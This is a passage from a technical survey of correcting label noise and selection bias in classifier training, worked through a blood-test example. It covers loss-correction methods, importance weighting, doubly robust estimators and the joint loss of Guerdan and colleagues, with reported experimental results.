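|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate α | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| False-negative rate β | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Share a of recorded positives truly negative | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share b of recorded negatives truly positive | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

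Both kinds of selection fit the framework, because neither changes P or Q. This matters because some measures of a classifier rank models correctly under any amount of contamination. One is the balanced error, the average of a classifier's error rate on positives and its error rate on negatives. Suppose a classifier misses a share m of the true positives and wrongly flags a share f of the true negatives. On the recorded positives its error rate is (1 − a)m + a(1 − f), and on the recorded negatives it is (1 − b)f + b(1 − m). The average of the two is

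(1 − a − b) × (m + f)/2 + (a + b)/2

The term (m + f)/2 is the true balanced error. Since a and b do not depend on the classifier, the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the recorded labels also has the lowest on the true labels. Menon and colleagues prove the same relationship for AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative (ties count half). A developer can therefore choose a model by either measure without knowing the noise rates or how the classes were sampled.

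For example, scoring the 3,200 tested people by risk group gives an AUC of 0.74 on their true labels and 0.65 on their test results. Discarding three quarters of the negatives leaves the measured AUC at 0.65. This value is too low, but the same formula relates measured AUC to true AUC for every model.

Ordinary accuracy lacks this property. Suppose a small group has a true rate of 20%. Its recorded rate is 22%, but 53% in the reduced data, so a classifier that predicts the more common label would call everyone in the group ill. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that to minimise the ordinary error rate, a developer needs to know a, b and the share of positives in the population where the classifier will work. That share cannot generally be determined from contaminated data. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is essentially the only measure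 whose best cut-off can be found from the recorded data alone. That cut-off is the recorded positive rate, 61% in the reduced data, so the group at 53% correctly falls below it.

Menon and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random in the training portions of several standard data sets and measuring performance on clean test data. In the hardest setting shown for a spam-detection set, they flipped 20% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. The balanced error rose from 6.9% to 10.5%, and the AUC fell from 97.5% to 95.1%. On a set of handwritten digits, the balanced error rose only from 3.6% to 4.1%. These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts that heavy noise requires more data and harms performance most on small data sets. The experiments did not include selection.

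Selection on features breaks the guarantee because it changes P and Q. High-risk people make up 56% of the ill in the population and 83% of the ill among those tested. Scoring by risk group has an AUC of 0.72 in the population and 0.74 among the tested. The best cut-off for balanced error is the true share of people who are ill, which is 18% in the population and 30% among the tested. The small group with an illness rate of 20% should therefore be flagged in the population but not among the tested. A developer has to weight the cases before using the recorded AUC to estimate the population's.

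Noise that varies with features also breaks the guarantee. If most of the cases the test misses are low-risk people, the recorded negatives contain a disproportionate number of low-risk cases and are no longer a mixture of P and Q. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best balanced error and AUC that any classifier could reach, acknowledges that its model of corrupted labels does not cover arbitrary feature-dependent noise.

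### When the decision changes the record

So far, selection has only determined which outcomes enter the data. A selection decision can also change how an outcome is measured, as may have happened in a well-known case in American health care.

Health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), an audit by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a widely used algorithm that predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Because unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In the terms used here, illness is the true label, cost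 is the recorded label, and the error rates depend on race.

Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the synthetic data that the auditors released, which imitate the statistical properties of the original records. They counted a patient as a recorded positive if the patient's cost was above the 55th percentile, the level that triggered a recommendation to enrol. They treated the number of active chronic conditions as the true measure of need and split it at the same percentile. Then they compared the few patients enrolled in the extra-help programme with everyone else.

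| | Patients | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Everyone | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The overall noise rates are almost exactly right for the unenrolled patients, who make up 99% of the total, but badly wrong for the enrolled. If half of a group of enrolled patients have high needs, about 75% of the group will have high costs. Correcting that 75% with the overall noise rates gives an estimate that 154% of the group have high needs, which is impossible.

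Guerdan and colleagues suggest that enrolment raises costs because patients under closer supervision receive more care even when they are no sicker. Enrolment would then cause some true negatives to be recorded as positives and fewer true positives to be missed, which is the pattern in the table.

Selection on the recorded label would produce much the same pattern. The programme chose patients partly by a score that predicts cost, and patients with high predicted costs tend to have high actual costs. If enrolment had no effect on cost, but high-cost patients were three to four times as likely to be enrolled as low-cost ones, the formulas for α′ and β′ would give a false-positive rate of 0.64 to 0.70 and a false-negative rate of 0.17 to 0.13, close to the observed figures. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that enrolment was not random and that unmeasured differences between patients could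 explain the gap. The two explanations cannot be separated using the released data.

The gap does not seem to be an accident of the synthetic data. When Guerdan and colleagues reran the generating program on the released records, the rates for enrolled patients were 0.65 and 0.14. The gap also does not undermine the audit's main finding, because Obermeyer and colleagues had tested for a difference in the programme's effect on Black and White patients and found none. But chronic conditions measure need imperfectly, because some go undiagnosed.

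The two explanations call for different corrections. If the score only selected high-cost patients, the developer can undo the sampling and use one pair of error rates for everyone. If enrolment raises costs, each decision needs its own pair of rates, as in the corrected loss that Guerdan and colleagues designed. Their loss still assumes that the rates do not vary with a patient's features. They concede that this assumption can be unreasonable, including in the case that Obermeyer and colleagues audited.

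## Losses that correct one problem at a time

A noise correction uses the error rates α and β, and a selection correction uses the labelling probability e(x). Suppose the health service in the running example knows that α is 0.10, β is 0.30, and e(x) is 0.20 for the low-risk group and 0.80 for the high-risk group.

### A loss that averages out the errors

The developer needs the loss for the true label but has only a test result, which may be wrong.

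Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, solved this problem in 2013. They looked for a replacement loss whose average over the test's errors equals the loss on the true label. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ be the ordinary loss when the true label is 1 or 0, and let c₁ and c₀ be the replacement loss when the recorded label is 1 or 0. An ill person tests positive with probability 1 − β and negative with probability β, so the replacement must satisfy

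(1 − β)c₁ + βc₀ = ℓ₁

A healthy person tests positive with probability α and negative with probability 1 − α, which gives

αc₁ + (1 − α)c₀ = ℓ₀

To solve for c₁, multiply the first equation by 1 − α and the second by β, and subtract. The factor left in front of c₁ is (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ, which equals 1 − α − β. The same steps with 1 − β and α give c₀:

c₁ = [(1 − α)ℓ₁ − βℓ₀] / (1 − α − β)

c₀ = [(1 − β)ℓ₀ − αℓ₁] / (1 − α − β)

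With the blood test's error rates, the corrected loss is c₁ = 1.5ℓ₁ − 0.5ℓ₀ after a positive test and c₀ = 1.17ℓ₀ − 0.17ℓ₁ after a negative one. A forecast of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11 if the patient is ill and 2.30 if the patient is healthy, so its corrected loss is −0.99 after a positive test and 2.67 after a negative one. Averaged over test results, the corrected loss matches the log loss on the true label. The average is 0.7 × (−0.99) + 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.11 for an ill patient and 0.1 × (−0.99) + 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.30 for a healthy one.

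The correction adjusts the average loss over a group, without identifying which test results are wrong. In a group where a share r of the results are positive, the average corrected loss is p̂ℓ₁ + (1 − p̂)ℓ₀, where p̂ = (r − α)/(1 − α − β). Training on the corrected loss is therefore the same as training on the corrected rate p̂. The correction raises the high-risk group's positive rate from 40% to 50% and lowers the low-risk group's from 16% to 10%.

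Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a simpler method for developers who need only a yes-or-no prediction. It keeps the recorded labels but weights the two kinds of mistake differently. Calling a recorded negative ill gets a weight of (1 + α − β)/2, which is 0.4 here, and calling a recorded positive healthy gets the remaining 0.6. The best classifier then predicts illness wherever the recorded rate is above 40%, which is where the true rate is above 50%. Developers were already using losses with unequal weights, and this result explained why such losses could tolerate label noise.

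They tested both methods on six small benchmark data sets by flipping training labels and measuring accuracy on clean ones. The corrected log loss was the best method more often than any other, but on a set of 270 heart patients its accuracy fell from 83% when they flipped 20% of the labels in each class to 57% when they flipped 40%.

### Backward and forward correction

If photographs fall into a hundred categories, a wrong label may be any of the other ninety-nine. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to many classes with a noise matrix T. The entry in row i and column j is the chance that a case truly in class i receives the label j. For the blood test, the row for healthy people is (0.9, 0.1) and the row for ill people is (0.3, 0.7).

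Backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. Here the inverse has rows (1.17, −0.17) and (−0.5, 1.5), which are the coefficients of c₀ and c₁ above.

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the forecast. If the model gives a patient a chance q of being ill, the patient's chance of testing positive is α + (1 − α − β)q. The developer compares that number with the test result:

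- after a positive test, the loss is −ln[α + (1 − α − β)q]
- after a negative test, it is −ln[1 − α − (1 − α − β)q]

In the high-risk group 40% test positive. The best fit is where 0.1 + 0.6q = 0.4, so the model learns q = 0.5.

Forward correction needs no matrix inverse, and its losses are never negative, but its guarantee is weaker. Averaged over the label noise, the backward loss equals the loss on clean labels for every model, while the forward loss is only guaranteed to have its minimum in the same place. The model must therefore be flexible enough to reach that minimum.

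In practice the forward version usually did better. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, a standard image set with 100 classes, Patrini and colleagues gave 60% of the images in each class the label of a similar class. A network trained without correction then classified 17.1% of the test images correctly, since the wrong label was more common than the right one. With the exact noise matrix, backward correction reached 36.8% and forward correction 68.4%, almost the 68.5% of a network trained on clean labels. When they mislabelled only 20%, backward correction reached 53.8%, which was worse than the 63.5% without correction, while forward correction reached 68.1%. They suspected that inverting the matrix causes numerical trouble or that the backward loss is harder to optimise, because its coefficients can differ by orders of magnitude.

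The gains were much smaller on natural label errors. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images with noisy labels, accuracy was 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with the backward loss and 69.8% with the forward loss. The same network trained on 50,000 images with clean labels reached 75.2%.

### Importance weights for noisy labels

A third method multiplies the ordinary loss on each recorded label by a weight. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, set the weight to the true frequency of a label among people with features x, divided by its recorded frequency. If r(x) is the recorded positive rate, the weights are

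- (r(x) − α) / [(1 − α − β) r(x)] for a recorded positive
- (1 − r(x) − β) / [(1 − α − β)(1 − r(x))] for a recorded negative

In the high-risk group, where r(x) is 0.40, a positive result gets a weight of 1.25 and a negative one 0.83. The positives then make up 0.40 × 1.25, or 50%, of the total weight. In the low-risk group, the weights are 0.63 and 1.07, and the positives' share falls to 10%.

These weights are never negative, because false positives alone keep r(x) from falling below α and missed cases keep 1 − r(x) from falling below β. The method therefore works with any loss and keeps a convex loss convex. The correction of Natarajan and colleagues can turn some convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum, into non-convex ones. However, the developer has to estimate r(x) before training, and if an estimate falls below α, the weight becomes negative. Liu and Tao found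 that an ordinary probabilistic classifier estimated r(x) poorly.

### Inverse-probability weighting

To correct for selection, a developer can let each labelled case stand for the unlabelled cases like it. A tested low-risk patient, who had a 0.20 chance of a test, counts five times, and a tested high-risk patient counts 1.25 times. For N people in all, the loss is

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / e(xᵢ), summed over the labelled cases

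A person with features x enters the sum with probability e(x) and contributes the loss ℓ divided by e(x). The average contribution is e(x) × ℓ/e(x) = ℓ, the same as if everyone had a label. This works if labelling depends only on the recorded features and e(x) is above zero everywhere. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit this result to a 2004 paper by Zadrozny. They multiply every weight by the overall labelling rate, which does not change the best model.

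With an error-free test, 160 low-risk and 800 high-risk patients test positive. After weighting, they count as 160 × 5 + 800 × 1.25 = 1,800 people, or 18% of the population. The developer should weight the held-out records as well, since Kimura and Hino show that ordinary cross-validation is biased when the labelled cases differ from the population.

### Imputation and the doubly robust estimator

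Imputation fills in the missing labels instead. The developer first uses the labelled cases to estimate m(x), the frequency of positives among people with features x. Each person, tested or not, then contributes the expected loss m(x)ℓ₁ + (1 − m(x))ℓ₀. With an error-free test, m(x) is 10% in one group and 50% in the other, which gives 800 + 1,000 = 1,800 ill people. Imputation does not need e(x), but its accuracy depends on the estimate of m(x).

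The doubly robust estimator starts from the imputed loss and uses the weighted labels to correct it. Let ℓ̂ᵢ be the imputed loss for person i. The estimator is

(1/N) Σ [ℓ̂ᵢ + (Sᵢ / e(xᵢ)) × (ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ)], summed over everyone

The second term is zero for people without a label. For a labelled person, it is the gap between actual and imputed loss, multiplied by the weight.

Suppose the developer's figures are ê(x) and m(x), while the real ones are e(x) and p(x). The error in the estimated rate of illness among people with features x is, on average,

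(e(x)/ê(x) − 1) × (p(x) − m(x))

If either figure is right, one factor is zero and so is the error. Suppose a developer wrongly imputes 30% for everybody but has the right labelling probabilities. Imputation alone gives 3,000 ill people. The tested low-risk patients include 160 positives, 320 fewer than the developer expected, and counting this shortfall five times removes 1,600. The tested high-risk patients include 320 more positives than expected, and counting this excess 1.25 times adds 400. The total is 1,800, which is correct.

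If the developer also uses the wrong labelling probability, 0.32 for everyone, the estimate is 17.5% for the low-risk group and 80% for the high-risk group. The overall estimate is then 30%, no better than with no correction.

### What each correction leaves behind

In practice, the test makes errors and doctors choose whom to test. For each correction used alone, the table shows the estimated share of people who are ill.

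| | Low-risk | High-risk | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| No correction | 16% | 40% | 28% |
| Noise correction alone | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Weighting alone | 16% | 40% | 20.8% |

Noise correction alone changes the overall estimate from 28% to (0.28 − 0.10)/0.60 = 30%, which is the true rate among the people tested but is further from the population rate of 18%. Weighting alone counts the 256 low-risk and 640 high-risk positives as 1,280 + 800 = 2,080 people, or 20.8%. This is much closer to 18%, but weighting doesn't change the estimated rate within either group, and both rates are still wrong.

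Imputation from the recorded labels also gives 20.8%, and so does the doubly robust estimator, which tolerates an error in one of e(x) and m(x) but does not correct wrong labels. Even if a developer knew the true rates of 10% and 50% and imputed them, the doubly robust estimator would give 20.8%, because its weighted second term compares the imputed rates with the test results and moves them to 16% and 40%.

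The uncorrected figure can be right by accident, in which case applying only one correction makes it wrong. Suppose a different test never flags a healthy person but misses 40% of the ill. Of the 960 ill people tested, 576 test positive, which is 18% of the 3,200 people tested and matches the population's rate. Noise correction alone changes the estimate to 30%, and weighting alone to 10.8%.

### When a partial correction does no harm

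Noise correction alone is enough if selection depends only on recorded features and the model is flexible enough to fit every kind of case. In the table's example, a model that uses the risk group learns the two groups' rates, 10% and 50%, without any weights. The developer can then get the population's rate of 18% by averaging the forecasts over all 10,000 people, not just the tested ones.

A simpler model does need weights. Suppose the model gives every patient the same forecast and the service offers a scan to anyone whose forecast risk is above 29%. Without correction, the forecast is 28% and nobody gets a scan. Correcting only the noise raises the forecast to 30%, so everybody gets a scan, although the true average risk is 18%. Kimura and Hino report that, in classical results, importance weights are useful mainly for parametric models, which have a fixed form. They also cite Gogolashvili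 and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that more flexible models can also need weights if they cannot represent the true pattern.

Weighting alone can be enough when the noise is symmetric and the developer only wants to know which label is more likely. The blood test's unequal error rates move the 50% threshold to a true rate of two thirds, but equal rates leave it at one half. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier proof that the best classifier stays the same even if the error rate varies from case to case, provided that it is equal for the two labels at each x. Natarajan and colleagues trained an uncorrected support vector machine, a standard classifier, on a dataset of two banana-shaped clusters. It was 90.8% accurate with clean labels and 88.5% accurate after they flipped 40% of them.

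The forecasts are still wrong, and so are decisions at other thresholds. If symmetric noise raises a group's recorded rate from 10% to 26%, a service that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 25% would treat the whole group by mistake.

Correcting only one problem also helps if selection and noise push the estimate in the same direction. With the test that misses only 5% of ill people, noise correction alone lowers the estimate from 35.5% to 30% and weighting alone to 25.3%, both closer to the true rate of 18%.

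### Negative losses and large weights

The noise-corrected loss magnifies chance variation. c₁ and c₀ differ by the ordinary difference in loss divided by 1 − α − β, so each extra positive result moves the average loss 1.67 times as far as it would with clean labels. If 40 of 100 people test positive, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the recorded rate and about 8 for the corrected rate. If α and β were both 0.45, the standard error of the corrected rate would be about 50 points, and 100 test results would give almost no information about the true rate.

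Backward correction can also fail in small groups. If people with certain features are all ill, about 70% of them should test positive, but in a group of ten, 8 may do so by luck. The corrected rate is then (0.8 − 0.1)/0.6, or 117%, and the average corrected loss is 1.17ℓ₁ − 0.17ℓ₀. As the forecast for the group approaches 1, ℓ₁ goes to zero and ℓ₀ grows without limit, so the average falls towards minus infinity. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain about such groups. Patrini and colleagues suggested mixing T with the matrix for no noise before inverting it, which in effect assumes that the noise is milder than estimated.

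Inverse-probability weights become unstable as e(x) approaches zero. If the doctors tested only 16 of the 8,000 low-risk patients, each tested patient would stand for 500 people, and one extra positive would add 5 percentage points to the estimated rate for the whole population. The doubly robust estimator applies the weights only to the gap between actual and imputed loss, so it is steadier if the imputation is good, but it cannot remove the chance variation in 16 results.

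Kimura and Hino describe two ways to limit the weights, both of which reduce variance but add some bias. The first raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a low-risk patient counts twice as much as a high-risk one instead of four times, and with an error-free test the estimated rate is 23.3%, between the unweighted 30% and the true 18%. The second adds λ times the target population's density to the denominator of the weight, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ.

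### Memorisation in large networks

Forward correction can fail even with the exact noise matrix. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) supplied that matrix, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still rose early in training and then fell, until the corrected network was no better than an uncorrected one. For years, researchers had blamed the disappointing results of noise correction on the difficulty of estimating the matrix.

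Feng and colleagues trace the decline to memorisation. The theory assumes that the network learns frequencies across many similar cases, but a large network can instead fit each training image separately. For a single patient, the forward loss −ln(0.1 + 0.6q) for a positive test is lowest at q = 1, and the loss for a negative test is lowest at q = 0. A network that fits every patient perfectly therefore repeats the recorded labels, just as it would without the correction. With two classes, this happens whenever α + β is below 1. The correction helps early in training because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual cases.

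Two of their experiments support this account. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on top, which cannot memorise much, forward correction clearly improved accuracy at high noise levels and made the predictions much better calibrated. When they increased the number of noisy labels per image, up to ten, the accuracy of forward correction rose steadily towards that of a method given information on which labels were correct.

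They then combined forward correction with pretraining and with Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two CIFAR sets have symmetric label noise, and Clothing1M has natural label errors. DivideMix is a competing method that tries to separate correct labels from wrong ones during training.

| | CIFAR-10, 50% noise | CIFAR-10, 90% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise | Clothing1M |
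|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.4 | 42.7 | 19.9 | 69.0 |
| Forward correction | 79.8 | 42.9 | 19.9 | 69.8 |
| Forward, Mixup, frozen pretrained network | 87.3 | 82.5 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Forward, Mixup, pretrained network trained further | 88.8 | 68.5 | 50.1 | 72.2 |
| DivideMix | 94.6 | 76.0 | 60.2 | 74.8 |

Forward correction alone adds almost nothing here. The combinations do much better on the CIFAR sets, but pretraining and Mixup would help an uncorrected network too, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from the correction. Freezing the network can also hurt performance, since the frozen version did worse than no correction on Clothing1M.

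Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, found a similar late decline, though their forward baseline was stronger, at 89.1% on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. At 80% noise, forward correction with the exact matrix reached 68.4% after the full 200 rounds of training, 72.0% with early stopping, and 73.7% with Mixup as well.

Their own method uses the model's forecast to estimate how likely each recorded label is to be correct. In the running example, a high-risk patient with a positive test has a 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 88% chance of being ill. For a low-risk patient with a positive test the chance is only 44%, so "healthy" is the more likely label despite the test. The method pushes the model towards the more likely label, in proportion to the gap in probability between that label and the next most likely one.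 For the low-risk patient the gap is only 12 points, so the push is weak. If the model had forecast a 1% risk, the gap would be 87 points and the push strong. This method gained 2.5 to 7 percentage points over forward correction trained for the same time, and 0.7 to 2.5 points over the version with early stopping and Mixup.

Liu (2021) proved in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* that loss correction very probably beats memorising the noisy labels for cases that appear often in the data, but has a real chance of doing worse for rare cases. Suppose the data contain three similar patients, all healthy, and two of them test positive. A network that memorises the results puts their risk at 67%. The corrected rate is (0.67 − 0.10)/0.60, or 94%, so the correction makes a bad forecast worse. This matters for selected data because they contain few of the kinds of people whom doctors seldom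 test.

Corrections that use a single noise matrix also depend on the errors being class-conditional. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) compared methods that estimate such a matrix on medical images. These methods did much worse when the error rate depended on the image than when the noise was symmetric. Even with symmetric noise, the estimates got worse and accuracy fell noticeably once more than half of the labels were wrong.

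Noise correction is now also used in training language models. In reinforcement learning, a program or a second model often scores each answer as right or wrong, and it makes mistakes. It may reject a correct fraction written in an unexpected form, or accept a wrong solution because of a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step". *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) studies a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Scoring errors shrink the expected difference between right and wrong answers by the factor 1 − α − β, and the paper proves that the model then settles at a lower rate of correct answers, however long it trains. Correcting for a reward model's estimated error rates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming, compared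 with the same reward model without correction. The scorer marks every answer the model writes, so there is no selection to correct.

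## One loss that corrects both

In the running example, the estimated share of ill people is 30% with noise correction alone and 20.8% with weighting alone. Applying both gives the correct share, 18%. Weighting estimates that 20.8% of tests would have been positive if the service had tested everyone, and correcting that figure for the test's errors gives (0.208 − 0.10)/0.60 = 0.18.

To train a model, the developer needs a loss that does the same. Guerdan and colleagues built one by dividing the noise-corrected loss by the labelling probability:

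(1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ) / e(xᵢ), summed over the labelled cases

Here c is the corrected loss, c₁ if the recorded label is 1 and c₀ if it is 0. They write the weight as w(x) = P(S = 1)/e(x) and average over only the labelled cases, which is equivalent. The overall labelling probability in the running example is 0.32, so a low-risk patient gets a weight of 1.6 and a high-risk patient gets 0.4.

### What the loss assumes

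Guerdan and colleagues had in mind decisions that can change the outcome, such as enrolling a patient in a programme. Each person has a true outcome and a recorded outcome under each possible decision, and the data show only the recorded outcome under the decision that someone actually made. To predict risk under one decision, the developer treats the people who received that decision as the labelled cases. The theorem has four assumptions:

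- The error rates under a decision do not vary with a person's features, and α + β is below 1. Each decision may have its own pair of rates.
- The outcome on a person's record is the one that belongs to the decision that person received (consistency).
- Among people with the same recorded features, the decision is unrelated to their true and recorded outcomes (ignorability).
- Everyone had some chance of receiving each decision (overlap).

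Guerdan and colleagues think ignorability is probably the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. According to the theorem, if all four hold, the expected value of the joint loss equals the expected loss on the true labels of the whole population.

### Why the average comes out right

A person with features x and true label y adds either c₁/e(x) or c₀/e(x) to the loss, depending on their recorded label. If they have no recorded label, they add nothing.

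Averaged over label errors, the corrected loss is ℓ₁ for an ill person and ℓ₀ for a healthy one, so a labelled person adds ℓ_y/e(x) on average. Each person gets a label with probability e(x), so averaging over selection as well gives a contribution of e(x) × ℓ_y/e(x) = ℓ_y, the ordinary loss on the true label. Adding up these averages for everyone and dividing by N gives the average loss the developer wanted.

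Both steps rely on ignorability. Averaging over the errors requires labelled people to have the same error rates as unlabelled people with the same features and true label. Averaging over selection requires ill and healthy people with the same features to have the same chance of being labelled. Guerdan and colleagues prove the theorem in the opposite order, first using the weights to turn the labelled population into the whole population and then inverting the noise matrix.

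The argument deals with one value of x at a time, so it also works when the error rates vary with the features, if the developer knows how they vary. For example, if the test misses 50% of ill low-risk patients and 20% of ill high-risk ones, the developer corrects each patient's loss with the rates for that patient's group. Assuming constant rates mainly makes them easier to estimate, and Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing methods for rates that differ between groups.

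### What a single record counts for

A positive test has the corrected loss 1.5ℓ₁ − 0.5ℓ₀. For a low-risk patient, the developer divides this by 0.20 and gets 7.5ℓ₁ − 2.5ℓ₀, so the record counts 7.5 times as a positive and minus 2.5 times as a negative. The table gives the figures for all 3,200 test results.

| | Low-risk, positive test | Low-risk, negative test | High-risk, positive test | High-risk, negative test | Total |
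|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 256 | 1,344 | 640 | 960 | 3,200 |
| Times each counts as a positive | 7.5 | −0.83 | 1.88 | −0.21 | |
| Times each counts as a negative | −2.5 | 5.83 | −0.63 | 1.46 | |
| Sum as positives | 1,920 | −1,120 | 1,200 | −200 | 1,800 |
| Sum as negatives | −640 | 7,840 | −400 | 1,400 | 8,200 |

The totals match the population, which has 1,800 ill people and 8,200 healthy ones. They also match within each group, with 800 ill people in the low-risk group and 1,000 in the high-risk group.

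Correcting for both problems increases the variance of the estimate. If one low-risk patient's result changes from negative to positive, the estimated number of ill people rises by 7.5 + 0.83 = 8.3. In general, one changed result moves the estimate by 1/[e(x)(1 − α − β)] people, so the destabilizing effects of the two corrections multiply. The 18% estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, twice what it would be with an error-free test. If the doctors had tested only 16 low-risk patients, one extra positive would raise the estimated rate for the whole population by 8.3 points, compared with 5 points from weighting alone.

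Training suffers too, because the backward-corrected loss can fall towards minus infinity, and the weights make it fall faster where labels are rare. Dividing the forward-corrected loss by e(x) would avoid negative losses, and the averaging over selection would work as before, but Guerdan and colleagues used the backward form.

### Simulated decisions

Guerdan and colleagues simulated data in which they knew every true outcome. Each case had one feature x between −1 and 1, and the true risk rose and fell repeatedly as x increased. The chance of receiving no intervention fell from 85% at x = −1 to 15% at x = 1. The task was to predict whether the outcome would occur without an intervention. They flipped outcomes at five pairs of error rates, each pair adding up to 0.4, and trained small neural networks on 60,000 cases. The table gives percentage accuracy on the true outcomes, averaged over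 ten runs.

| Error rates | α = 0, β = 0.4 | α = 0.1, β = 0.3 | α = 0.2, β = 0.2 | α = 0.3, β = 0.1 | α = 0.4, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.4 | 68.2 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
| Noise correction, known rates | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| Noise correction and weights, known rates | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Noise correction, estimated rates | 72.4 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 65.9 |
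| Noise correction and weights, estimated rates | 69.1 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 64.6 |
| Trained on true outcomes | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 76.9 |

With α = 0 and β = 0.4, the uncorrected network was hardly better than chance. The recorded rate is 0.6 times the true rate, so it exceeds 50% only where the true rate is above 83%, and the network predicts 0 almost everywhere. Correcting for noise with the known noise rates raised accuracy to 67.1%, and adding the weights raised it to 73.7%, close to the 77.1% of a network trained on the true outcomes.

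The weights added 5 to 7 points in every column when the rates were known. A fully flexible model would not need them, because whether an example is labelled depends only on x. They probably helped here because these networks had limited capacity and training time and fitted the densely labelled region best.

When α and β were equal, however, training without correction worked best. Equal error rates leave the 50% threshold unchanged, so the joint loss added variance without removing any error that affected accuracy. The experiment did not include a network with weights but no noise correction, so it does not isolate the effect of weighting.

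In practice, a developer has to estimate the rates and the weights. With estimates of both, the joint loss no longer had an advantage, even though the conditions that Guerdan and colleagues used to estimate the rates held exactly in the simulation. Averaged over the five columns, accuracy was 67.8% for noise correction alone and 66.9% for both corrections, compared with 73.8% for both when the rates were known. They suggest that errors in the weights, which also have to be estimated, can make training less stable.

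Both versions beat the networks that did not account for the decision. A network trained on the true outcomes of everyone, with and without the intervention, reached only about 61%, because it learned an average of two different risk curves.

### Health insurance and job training

Guerdan and colleagues also used data from two randomised experiments, to which they added selection bias and label errors. The first was a 2008 lottery that Oregon used to expand access to public health insurance. The data cover 12,994 people, and the model predicted whether a person would be diagnosed with a chronic condition within a year. To create selection bias, they removed every lottery winner with a household income above the federal poverty line, about 10% of the winners. The second was a job-training programme for people on low incomes, with 297 trained and 425 untrained participants, and the model predicted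 unemployment. They added 2,490 untrained people from the general population, who had higher incomes and more education, to the training data but not the test data.

Nobody can observe how the same person would have done under the other decision, so the experiments measured the error in the estimated average effect of the insurance offer or the training. Without noise correction, this error depended heavily on the label error rates. With noise correction and known rates, the networks did about as well as ones trained on true labels, and weighting made no noticeable difference.

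Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their networks were flexible enough to learn the right frequencies without weights. The design of the Oregon test may also have limited what the weights could correct. No winner above the poverty line remained in the training data, and weighting could not make up for that group's absence. The average effect is also a coarse measure. It was only 1.5 percentage points in the Oregon data, so networks that ignored the decision, and therefore predicted an effect near zero, also scored well.

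### Three estimators for ratings

*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to recommender systems, which predict how each user would rate each item. Most ratings are missing because users choose what to rate. The ratings that exist may differ from what users think, because people follow public opinion, fill in forms carelessly or post fake ratings to promote a product.

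A case is now a pair of one user and one item, and N is the number of pairs. The true label Y is 1 if the user really likes the item, the recorded label Ỹ is the rating the user gives or would give, and S is 1 if that rating is on record. (Li and colleagues write ρ₁₀ for α, ρ₀₁ for β, o for S and p for the labelling probability.) Let c be the corrected loss on the recorded rating, ĉ a guess at c from an imputation model, and ê(x) the estimated labelling probability. The three estimators of the average loss are sums over all pairs:

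- imputation: (1/N) Σ [S c + (1 − S) ĉ]
- weighting: (1/N) Σ S c / ê(x)
- doubly robust: (1/N) Σ [ĉ + (S / ê(x)) × (c − ĉ)]

The weighting estimator is the joint loss of Guerdan and colleagues. The other two are the imputation and doubly robust estimators from the previous section, with the corrected loss in place of the ordinary one. Setting ĉ to zero turns the doubly robust estimator into the weighting estimator, and setting ê(x) to 1 turns it into the imputation estimator, so one theorem covers the bias of all three.

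### What happens when the inputs are wrong

Suppose the developer uses the error rates α̂ and β̂ when the real ones are α and β. The corrected loss for a pair with true label 1 then averages to ω₁₁ℓ₁ + ω₀₁ℓ₀, where

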